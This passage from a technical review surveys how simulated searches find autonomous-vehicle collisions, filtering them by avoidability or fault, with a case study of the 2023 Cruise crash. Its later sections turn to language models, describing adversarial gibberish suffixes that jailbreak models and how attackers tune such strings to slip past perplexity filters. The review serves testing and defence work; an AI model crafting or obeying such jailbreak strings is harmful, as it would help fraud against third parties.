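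After each collision, they rewound the simulation by 2.0 seconds, based on human reaction times. They first tried up to 100 combinations of three of the original planner's settings, such as how wide an area it monitored for other vehicles. If one avoided the collision, they called the failure planner-specific. Otherwise, they handed control to a separate "greedy-safe" driver. This driver had learned to estimate how likely each action was to lead to a collision, and at each step it picked the safest of 30 randomly sampled actions. The other cars kept running their policies during the rerun and could react to the new driving, unlike those in STRIVE's search for a safe path.

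| Scene and other drivers | Collisions | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the safe driver | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turning, similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turning, diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing traffic, similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing traffic, diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 collisions, 134 (26%) were never avoided, including a cluster in which another car left its course and drove at the ego vehicle. One of the avoidable collisions revealed a plain defect in the planner. The car ahead stopped partway through a turn, and the ego vehicle braked, then accelerated into it because the stopped car had left the area the ego vehicle was monitoring. Widening that area would have prevented the crash, though Nishiyama and colleagues note that it could also affect the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

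A successful rerun proves that a safe response existed for a driver with the same powers and information, but a failed rerun does not prove that none existed. The greedy-safe driver learned its estimates of danger from a baseline that acted at random, so a better driver might have avoided some of the remaining 134 collisions.

The 2.0-second rewind also gave the ego vehicle enough time to stop from its top speed of 2 m/s, since it could brake at 1 m/s². Braking would halve the distance it travelled in that time, so it could avoid almost anything stationary. Most truly unavoidable collisions must therefore have involved another vehicle moving into its path or hitting it.

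### The largest feasible region

Rerunning every crash filters out unavoidable collisions only after the search has found them, so the search can still spend time on scenes where no response would work. To prevent this, researchers need to estimate during the search whether the ego vehicle can still escape. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest feasible region, the set of all states from which some driver could still avoid a collision.

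Let $h(s)$ be −1 when every other vehicle is more than 0.1 metres from the ego vehicle, and 18 when one is closer. For a starting state $s$, define

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the ways the ego vehicle could drive. The maximum takes the worst moment of each drive, and the minimum then takes the best drive. If $V^*(s) \le 0$, at least one way of driving stays clear for good, and the state belongs to the region. If $V^*(s) > 0$, every way of driving leads to contact.

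Nobody can try every way of driving, so Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on 300,000 recorded interactions to estimate $V^*$. Two existing driving programs controlled the ego vehicle in these recordings, mostly in ordinary traffic but against an adversary in a third of cases. The training method weights errors in one direction nine times as heavily as errors in the other, which pushes the estimate towards the best actions in the data. A manoeuvre that neither program tried is therefore unlikely to count as an escape.

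FREA rewards an attacking vehicle for reaching a point on the ego vehicle's route, as long as the ego vehicle remains inside the estimated region. When the ego vehicle leaves the region or is about to, the attacker is instead trained to make escape possible again. Chen and colleagues compared this attacker with one that had no such constraint and one that only lost reward when escape became impossible. The table gives collision rates at intersections in two simulated towns.

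| Attacker | Town05 | Town02 |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidability constraint | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Penalty | 11.3% | 24.3% |
| FREA's switch of objective | 5.0% | 5.7% |

The switch works much like a hard limit, and in Town02 the penalty had far less effect. A fall in collisions shows that the attacks became milder, but it doesn't show that the missing collisions were unavoidable. Chen and colleagues also measured how much of each collision the ego vehicle spent outside the estimated region. FREA did better on this measure, but the same network produces both the measure and the constraint.

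Another of their experiments suggests that the constraint also removed useful failures. They ran two planners, Expert and PlanT, against the same trained attackers in Town05. Against the unconstrained attacker, Expert collided in 36% of runs and PlanT in 61%. If the runs are roughly comparable, PlanT collided and Expert did not in at least 25% of them. Against FREA, PlanT collided in only 10% of runs altogether. The constrained search therefore seems to have found fewer of PlanT's avoidable failures, although a larger share of the failures it found may have been avoidable.

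Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. Following earlier work, they chose settings that brought the network's average output close to zero. This keeps the safe and unsafe examples balanced, but it does not test whether the boundary is in the right place. FREA's attackers also sometimes crossed solid yellow lines or reversed for a second attempt, so the behaviour in a scene can be implausible even when the ego vehicle has a way to escape.

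### SaFeR: a traffic prior combined with the feasible region

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by adding a naturalness prior. Its traffic model chooses a vehicle's next move from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. SaFeR considers only the 20 moves that the model rates most likely for the attacker, then picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the ego vehicle without taking the ego vehicle out of the feasible region. If all 20 would take the ego vehicle out of that region, SaFeR picks the least bad.

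Cui and colleagues tested each attack twice on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. When the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path without reacting, it collided in 76.1% of scenes. When a planner that could react drove instead, it avoided a collision in 86.5% of scenes. Removing the feasible region but keeping the prior raised the collision rate under replay from 76.1% to 82.7% and lowered the reacting planner's success rate from 86.5% to 52.7%. Evidently, keeping an attacker's moves probable under the prior doesn't guarantee that the ego vehicle can avoid a collision.

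Cui and colleagues call the second figure the solution rate, but "solved" means only that one planner avoided a crash, and data from that planner helped train the feasibility network. The rate is also an awkward measure of success for a failure search, because a crash lowers it whether the scene was impossible or the planner made a mistake that another driver would have avoided. A milder attack also raises the rate. When SaFeR chose from only the 10 most likely moves, the solution rate rose to 90.1%, but the collision rate under replay fell to 20.3%. A tester looking for planner defects would be most interested in avoidable crashes, which the solution rate doesn't separate from unavoidable ones.

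### ScenePilot: solvable scenes that defeat the planner

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for those crashes directly. They describe a "boundary band" of scenes that are physically solvable but where the planner still fails. They object that FREA's feasible region depends on a particular controller. The objection has some force against Chen and colleagues' estimate, which they learned from the driving of two programs, but not against the definition, since $V^*$ takes the best of all possible drivers.

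ScenePilot replaces the learned estimate with a formula. For each pair of vehicles, it computes the distance they need if both brake as hard as possible without delay. It compares this with the actual gap, both along and across the ego vehicle's direction of travel, and gives credit for sideways movement the car could still make before impact. The result is a score, $\sigma$, which Ruan and colleagues treat as feasible at zero or above. A second score, $\phi$, comes from a small neural network that learns during the search how likely the current planner is to crash. The attacker's objective is

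$$\max J_\phi \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_\sigma \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $J_\phi$ and $J_\sigma$ are discounted totals of the two scores over a scene and $\varepsilon$ sets how much room the ego vehicle must have.

In a total, a few impossible moments could go unnoticed among many harmless ones, so Ruan and colleagues check every step. They train the attacker to restore feasibility whenever the current or next step falls below the threshold. They also vary the threshold during training, and the collision rate shows how quickly failures disappear as the ego vehicle gets more room.

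| Required margin $\varepsilon$ | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0.0% |

For their "physical limit", Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle can brake at no more than 3.0 m/s², less than half the 6.5 m/s² in *Teach-to-Crash*. At that rate, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 37.5 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, even with an instant reaction. That is slightly more than the human model in Regulation No. 157 needs with all its delays. The assumption may come from SafeBench, the simulation framework they used, since Chen and colleagues followed its guidelines when they limited their own attackers to accelerations between −3 and 3 m/s². If the simulated car can't brake harder, the limit is right for the simulation. For an ordinary car on a dry road, it would exclude as unavoidable many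 crashes that hard braking could prevent, along with any evidence that the planner brakes too gently.

For the main comparison, Ruan and colleagues trained the attacker on each of 80 routes, kept the ten most dangerous runs from each, and replayed them against three learned planners. The planners crashed in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest competing method, which uses a language model to help write scenarios as code. ScenePilot's scenes also had a smaller share of moments with a negative $\sigma$, a measure that again comes from the method's own constraint. This share excludes the last 0.8 seconds, because Ruan and colleagues regard the collision as unavoidable by then.

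The fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that safe responses existed. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned one of the planners on generated crashes, separately for each of eight scene types. They then tested it on routes not used in training, with about 40 scenes of each type drawn from several generators. The average crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2% after training on ScenePilot's scenes, and to 13.4% after training on ChatScene's.

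| Type of scene | Before | After ChatScene | After ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 77.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Unprotected left turn | 85.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Obstacle on a straight road | 95.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Obstacle while turning | 85.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Average of all eight types | 85.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

ScenePilot's lead in the average comes from lane changes and left turns. Over the other six types together, the planner trained on ChatScene's scenes crashed in about 2% of tests, compared with about 6% for the planner trained on ScenePilot's. The overall difference is therefore hard to attribute to the avoidability constraint.

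The fall from 85.4% matters more for avoidability than the difference between the two methods. A planner that receives only four numbers about its surroundings, one of which indicates whether a vehicle is ahead, learned to avoid crashing in most of the test scenes. Most of the original crashes were therefore probably avoidable, including many in scenes from generators without a feasibility constraint.

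But the retrained planner drove each scene from the beginning and had trained on one type of danger at a time, so it could have learned to be cautious before the attacker did anything. Ruan and colleagues also reported the best of several saved versions of each planner. To exclude versions that had learned to stop, they required only that the planner complete more than 30% of the route. A composite score that also covers route completion and driving quality rose from 0.525 to 0.898, which suggests the improvement wasn't mainly due to cars standing still.

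### When the clock should start

Every collision is unavoidable at the instant before impact. A filter that starts checking for a safe response too late therefore treats a collision as unavoidable even when the vehicle created the emergency by following too closely or approaching a blind spot too fast. This is the main objection to avoidability filters, because failing to slow down in time is one of the defects a driving test should find.

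Suppose the obstacle 22 metres ahead is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. If the test considers only responses after she appears, a driver with a 0.75-second delay and 6.5 m/s² of braking cannot stop in time from 15 m/s, and the filter discards the crash. The same driver could just stop in time from 12.7 m/s. If the test also considers the two seconds before she appears, when the van is already in view, the car can slow to that speed by braking at about 1.2 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. The crash is then avoidable and stays in the results. In the Tempe crash, a two-second window would likewise leave out most of the time between detection and impact.

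If the rerun starts earlier, though, the alternative driver may benefit from hindsight, as in STRIVE's roundabout. That driver may slow for this van because the simulation has already shown that somebody is behind it. With enough warning, the driver can avoid almost any crash by staying away, so the filter removes almost nothing. An earlier start also makes the rerun less relevant to the original failure. Nishiyama and colleagues kept their rewind short because a longer one could completely change how the scene unfolds.

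Limiting what the alternative driver knows removes much of the hindsight problem. The driver may slow for the van only if it follows a rule that would make it slow for every similar van, and the tester can then measure how much that rule delays ordinary traffic. If it adds a few seconds per trip, the original planner was probably driving too fast. If the car would have to crawl down every street with parked vehicles, most people would accept some remaining risk.

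It also helps to report the latest moment when a specified driver could still have prevented the crash, instead of a yes-or-no label. In the pedestrian example, a perfect braker could start braking as late as 0.31 seconds after she appears, while the driver with a 0.75-second delay would have had to slow down before she appeared. An engineer could then see whether to work on the car's reactions or its approach speed. Whether the car had a duty to slow down depends on rules of fault, under which a driver can be at fault for an unavoidable crash or not at fault for a preventable one.

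### Refusals and honest reports

Unlike a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, a language model nearly always has a safe response. It can decline a request, say that it does not know, or report that it cannot complete a task. In the suffix attacks that Jain and colleagues tested, the model could have refused every harmful request, however strange the attached string. A filter that keeps only avoidable failures would therefore keep essentially all of these, including those caused by gibberish. It would also keep failures from contrived prompts, since even an elaborate story rarely prevents a model from declining.

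We still have to choose which model serves as the alternative, when it takes over, and what it knows. It could be an ideal model, a different existing model, or the same model sampled again. It could take over at the final reply or several turns earlier, and it could know only what the original model had read or also which documents were false. These choices seldom change the verdict, because refusing at the last turn, the least demanding alternative, is usually enough to avoid the failure. Even when an audit uses a coding task that no honest solution can complete, the model can still report that the task is impossible.

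The filter is useful, however, when a scenario offers only harmful options. A test might put a model in charge of a simulated railway switch, accept only "left" or "right" as output, place a person on each track, and count any injury as a failure. No model could pass, so the result doesn't measure how well the model chooses. Allowing the model to refuse doesn't solve the problem if doing nothing also injures someone. In a less artificial setting, an agent that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system may do harm whether it continues or stops, so a tester would have to go back to the decision to begin the move to find a safe response.

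Sometimes a failure is unavoidable only because of how the judge scores replies. If the judge marks any answer to a medical question as dangerous and any refusal as unhelpful, every reply fails, even though a careful answer might have helped a real patient. Before discarding such a failure, the tester should write one reply that ought to pass and submit it to the judge. If the judge rejects that reply too, the scoring needs repair, and the scenario may still be usable.

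## Collisions in which the automated vehicle is not at fault

The ego vehicle is at fault in a collision if it broke a rule, and the collision is avoidable if another driver in its place could have prevented it. Often both are true, but either can be true without the other. The table gives an invented example of each combination, assuming that a competent driver takes control two seconds before impact.

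| | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| At fault | The ego vehicle runs into the back of a queue that has been in view for 200 metres | The ego vehicle enters a junction with no room to leave it, gets stuck, and a lorry hits it ten seconds later |
| Not at fault | Another car visibly runs a red light, and the ego vehicle, which has a green light and room to brake, drives on | A lorry hits the ego vehicle from behind while it waits, boxed in, at a red light |

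An avoidability filter keeps collisions that the automated vehicle could have avoided, and a fault filter keeps those for which it was at fault. A fault filter therefore discards a collision in which the vehicle drives on through its green light, although an engineer could fix that planner. It keeps a collision in which the vehicle is stuck in the junction, which an avoidability filter with a two-second window would discard.

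### The search for the likeliest collision

The search that found pedestrians walking into a stopped car used adaptive stress testing, a method that researchers first applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to cars. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice earns a reward and leads to a new state. At each time step the searcher, not the car, picks each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The simulator then moves the scene forward and returns whether a collision has happened and how likely the step was. The searcher's choices fix everything random in the simulation, so the same sequence of choices always reproduces the same run.

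The reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on reaching a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,D & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -\log\bigl(1 + M(a)\bigr) & \text{at any other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the remaining distance between car and pedestrian and $M(a)$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the chosen action $a$ from the typical action $\mu$:

$$M(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

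The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each part of the action normally varies. In this model the parts vary independently, so $M^2$ is the sum of their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. For a normal distribution, $\log p(a)$ equals a constant minus $M^2/2$, so a smaller $M$ means a more likely action. The total reward is highest for a collision reached through likely actions.

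Koren and colleagues gave a pedestrian's sideways acceleration a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². A swerve at 0.5 m/s² is thus five standard deviations from the mean and incurs a penalty of $\log 6$, or about 1.8 points. Over 100 steps, this would add up to about 180 points, less than 2% of the penalty for ending without a collision.

The pedestrian model matters more than the size of this penalty. The model's typical action is zero acceleration, wherever the car is, so a swerve towards the car is exactly as probable as an equal swerve away from it. People avoid moving cars, but the likelihood term does not capture that. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model could depend on the vehicle's position and the pedestrian's attention.

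Koren and colleagues tested a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph, from three starting arrangements of pedestrians. The driving software ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road. In one arrangement, the car would hit a pedestrian who started 4 metres from the middle of the lane and kept walking. The better of their two search methods found this collision with a penalty of 1.7 points, and they blamed the car for not watching the kerb. In the other two arrangements, a pedestrian had to turn towards the car to be hit, with penalties of 62 and 52 points, and they blamed the pedestrian.

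The likelihood term worked as intended when ordinary walking was enough to expose a defect. Once the software handles ordinary walking from a given start, the most likely remaining collision is one that the pedestrian causes, so such results become more common as the software improves. Koren and colleagues attributed the problem to the definition of failure, which covered any collision. They proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, which requires a formal model of responsibility.

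### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, a developer of driving systems. RSS turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when others could be harmed, into rules that a computer can check. It aims for a car that never causes an accident. It does not aim for a car that is never in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

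It formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. The first becomes a minimum distance. If a car at speed $v_r$ follows a car at speed $v_f$, the safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{min brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max brake}}} \right]_+ ,$$

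where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula describes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as the rules allow for, at $a_{\text{max brake}}$. The rear car spends its response time $\rho$ accelerating at $a_{\text{acc}}$, and then brakes at $a_{\text{min brake}}$, the least that the rules demand of it.

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must respond properly. During its response time it may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$, and after that it must brake at $a_{\text{min brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. A driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the collision that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that on a single lane, a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front, provided that the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed.

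The fifth rule largely removes the cell in the table above for avoidable collisions in which the driver is not at fault. Under this rule, a driver who goes through a green light and hits a car that is visibly running a red one is at fault, because the driver could have avoided the collision. Whether a driver is at fault for failing to avoid a collision therefore depends partly on which rules the tester adopts.

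### Building fault into the search

Corso and colleagues adopted only the distance rules, along the road and across it. At every time step they classified the car's behaviour as proper or improper. If $\tau$ is a sequence of searcher's actions, $E$ the set of sequences that end in a collision, and $f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)$ the fraction of time steps in which the car behaved improperly, the new failure set is

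$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}.$$

The tester chooses the threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$. The search is no longer rewarded when a pedestrian walks into a properly stopped car. For runs that end without a qualifying failure, Corso and colleagues replaced the distance term in the penalty with one based on $f_{\text{imp}}$, assuming that more improper driving means a collision is closer. As printed, the formula subtracts more points when $f_{\text{imp}}$ is higher, which would steer the search away from improper driving. This is presumably a slip, since their explanation and results both indicate the opposite.

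They compared the two rewards on a crosswalk with one pedestrian. They trained a search policy with each reward, drew 1,000 action sequences from each policy, and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the most common result was a collision in which the car had done nothing improper. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every run they kept, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. The RSS reward favors such collisions, so the result confirms that a search can find them but doesn't show how useful they are to an engineer.

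Corso and colleagues describe a collision from each search. In the original search, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. In the RSS search, the car failed to stop at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, and they call the car clearly to blame. However, the cause was sensor noise, which the search controls. The search could still mislead the car's sensors when the pedestrian's recklessness no longer earned reward, and the value of that failure depends on whether real sensors err in the same way.

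Corso and colleagues found the failures that the car caused at the two-car crosswalk by using their diversity reward, not the RSS reward. They left combining the two rewards to future work.

The measure of fault depends on how long the simulation runs. A car that ignores an obstacle for one second has behaved improperly for 25% of a four-second run but only 5% of a twenty-second run. With a threshold of 10%, the car would be at fault only in the shorter run. The measure can also count improper behavior that did not cause the collision.

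Under the sideways rule, a car that ought to brake can avoid blame. In Corso and colleagues' version, danger begins when the gaps along and across the road are both too small, and the car's duty depends on which gap became too small last. Suppose a pedestrian standing at the kerb steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The gap along the road was already too small, so the sideways gap is the last to become too small, and the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards her. It could hit her at full speed without taking any improper action, although braking at 0.7 g would have cut the impact speed to about 4.4 m/s.

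### How the parameters assign blame

Corso and colleagues set both braking values along the road at 0.7 g and the allowed acceleration at 0.1 g. They set the response time at zero because their simulated car reacts without delay. They warn that industrial users should choose these values carefully. For a car at 15 m/s, changing the response time greatly changes the safe distance.

| Response time | Stationary obstacle | Car ahead also at 15 m/s |
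|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16.4 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 25.1 m | 8.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 34.1 m | 17.7 m |

If the response time is zero and both cars brake equally hard, a car following another at the same speed needs no gap, so tailgating always counts as proper. These assumptions made no difference with one car and one pedestrian, but in the paper's scene with two cars they could have meant that the second car was not blamed for some failures in which it followed too closely.

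Assuming a longer response time requires the car to keep a larger following distance, but also allows it more time to react to a sudden obstacle. Suppose a crate falls off a lorry and lands 20 metres ahead of the same car. The car does nothing for 0.4 seconds, then brakes at 0.7 g and hits the crate at about 5.7 m/s. With a response time of zero, the car is at fault because it should have braked when it was 16.4 metres from the crate, 0.24 seconds after the crate landed. With a response time of half a second, the situation is dangerous as soon as the crate lands, but the car has half a second to begin braking and uses only 0.4, so it has behaved properly and the filter discards the crash.

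Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. If $a_{\text{max brake}}$ is infinite, a driver must treat every car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. If it is too low, a driver can follow the rules and still hit a car that brakes hard.

A recent search method shows how much the choice of standard matters on realistic traffic. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) attribute a collision to the driving software if a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. In the terms used here, that is a test of avoidability by a reference driver, although they call it responsibility. They trained a simulated attacker to cause collisions of this kind and judged the results by three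 models:

| Reference model | Collisions attributed to the driving software |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model, from UN Regulation No. 157 | 88.7% |
| Japanese competent-driver model | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three agree | 73.8% |

Only 2.2% of the collisions were unpreventable under every model, but for almost a quarter the verdict depended on the model. When Xiao and colleagues moved the same attacker to recorded German roundabouts, the share that was preventable under the first model fell to 57.5%. They suggest that a reference driver that responds by braking along its path has fewer ways to avoid a collision when the conflict comes from the side. Such a model may therefore classify a collision as unpreventable even though a good driver could have steered around it.

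### The San Francisco crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. Cruise commissioned reports on the crash from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The woman had entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. Police cited both the woman and the Nissan's driver, who fled, and found the driver "most at fault".

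Exponent reconstructed what happened next from the taxi's recordings.

| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the taxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
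| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

A machine could have avoided the first impact, though a human driver probably could not have. Exponent calculated that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. A human driver typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would have needed more than another second to stop. Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, since the taxi was then about 23 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in under 7 metres.

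Under an RSS filter, whether the taxi was at fault for this impact depends on the assumed response time. The calculation here treats the pedestrian as a stationary obstacle from the moment she landed and uses Corso and colleagues' braking values. With a response time of zero, the taxi should have braked about 0.6 seconds before impact, so it failed to act for about a third of a second when it had a duty to. With a response time of one second, it was not yet required to brake when it hit her, so it was not at fault. Even with a response time of zero, the lapse is a small part of the roughly eight seconds after she entered the crosswalk, so a threshold of 10% improper steps would discard the crash.

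Other rules might have put the taxi at fault earlier. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, because it predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to safeguard her, and Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation. A filter based only on distances does not test whether the taxi met this requirement.

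### What a fault filter would have missed

If a search had produced this crash in simulation before October 2023, a filter based on the police finding of fault would have removed it, along with evidence of at least three defects. The taxi's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own path. It tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, and it braked half a second later than it could have.

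The third and by far the worst defect was in how the taxi behaved after the impact. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map, so the taxi drove on. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have continued without checking.

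That judgement does not depend on who caused the first collision or whether anyone could have avoided it. Cruise's handling of the crash shows how easily a focus on blame can lead people to overlook this. Quinn Emanuel found that company leaders, intent on correcting reports that blamed the taxi, publicised the Nissan's role and left out the dragging. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

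Koopman notes that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A naturalness prior would probably also have scored the sequence as very unlikely. Koopman replies that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to events that others start, because such events are bound to happen.

Defenders of fault filters can answer that the dragging was a separate failure and needs a separate score. A tester could let the simulation run for ten seconds after any contact, whoever caused it, and count a failure if the car moves before it has established where everyone is. The Cruise taxi would fail this test within two seconds of impact, regardless of the Nissan driver's guilt. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging entirely.

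This is a good answer, but it changes how the search must work. Adaptive stress testing ends a run as soon as it reaches a failure, so it never simulates the aftermath. Filtering out not-at-fault collisions also removes the starting points for the second test. It would be better to keep every collision, label each by fault, and continue the simulation after impact. The simulator must also be able to model a person under a car and what the car's sensors can detect of her. A test that gave the software her exact position would have missed the error behind the dragging.

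The rule for the second test also needs care, because a car that has stopped on a railway crossing may have to move before it has reliably located everyone. Scoring what the car does after an impact also doesn't reveal earlier defects, such as failing to consider a collision in the next lane. To catch those, the tester has to keep avoidable collisions even when someone else is at fault.

### Attackers and third parties

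With language models, the user is nearly always to blame for a failure found by an attack. Someone who adds a gibberish suffix to a request for a fake bank letter is trying to commit fraud, and most people would hold them chiefly responsible. A filter that discarded every failure in which the user was at fault would discard almost everything that automated red-teaming finds.

In the simulated crosswalk test, a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car mostly endangers himself. When an attacker uses a language model to write a fraudulent letter, however, the person who loses money is the recipient, who did nothing wrong and never used the model. The attacker's guilt therefore does not settle whether the developer should have prevented the harm. People and companies owe a duty of care to those their actions could harm, and the attacker and the developer can both owe one to the recipient.

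Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let drivers make reasonable assumptions about others because driving would otherwise be impossible. A developer could defend a language model the same way, by assuming that users act in good faith. That assumption is plausible for a tool shared by ten colleagues, but much less so for a public chatbot, which some people will certainly try to misuse. Asking who is harmed still helps to sort the results. If a user works for an hour to make a model insult him and nobody else sees the reply, the developer has less reason to treat it as a serious failure than if the same effort produces a letter used to empty a stranger's bank account.

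## Gibberish attack strings and perplexity filters

A developer can try to detect attacks on a language model before they reach it. Adversarial suffixes seem easy to detect because ordinary text hardly ever resembles them. The usual tool is a filter that rejects text with high perplexity. A failure search can use perplexity as a realism constraint, so tests of these filters also show how much less often attacks succeed when they have to look more natural.

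### Perplexity of a whole text and of a window

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. If the $n$ tokens of a text have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity of the text is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/n},$$

the inverse of their geometric mean. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is $1000^{1/5}$, or about 4. The model was about as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 40.

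In a long text, the ordinary words dilute this effect. Suppose a 180-token request has a perplexity of 20, and someone adds a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole message has a perplexity of only about 37. A windowed filter therefore computes perplexity separately for short stretches and rejects the message if any stretch scores too high. With ten-token windows, the two that cover the suffix would score about 10,000 on average, and the filter would reject the message.

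Perplexity has no universal scale because it depends on the model that assigns the probabilities. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports perplexities for 5,000 ordinary English requests to chatbots, scored by four open models. 90% of the requests scored below 245 with Mistral-7B and below 536 with Qwen2.5-7B. A filter with a threshold of 300 would therefore block less than 10% of the requests if it used Mistral-7B and more than 10% if it used Qwen2.5-7B.

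### The first filters and their false alarms

Jain and colleagues tested a plain filter and a windowed one on their 20-token suffixes. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so neither filter blocked any of those requests. The windowed filter caught every suffix on all five models. The plain filter caught every suffix on four models and 99% on ChatGLM-6B. Because both filters check only for unusual wording, a plainly worded request for help with fraud would pass.

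An attacker who knows about the filter can search for strings that both work and read fluently. In 2023, the available optimiser could not achieve both. With a modest emphasis on fluency, the strings nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and requests succeeded about as often as they did with no attack. With more emphasis, requests succeeded less often with a suffix than without one. Jain and colleagues concluded that the defence held against current optimisers and left open whether better ones would defeat it.

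The filters also blocked ordinary prompts. On a standard set of harmless instructions, the plain filter blocked 6.3% on average and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%, with a high of 16.2% for Guanaco-7B. If one message in 10,000 carried an attack suffix, the plain filter would block about 630 ordinary messages for every attack it stopped. Jain and colleagues considered these error rates untenable and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

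### The N-gram threat model

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, returned to the problem with a simpler filter and stronger attacks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. Their filter replaces the neural network with counts of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, from a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. If $C(a)$ is the number of times token $a$ occurs and $C(a,b)$ the number of times $b$ comes directly after it, then

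$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}.$$

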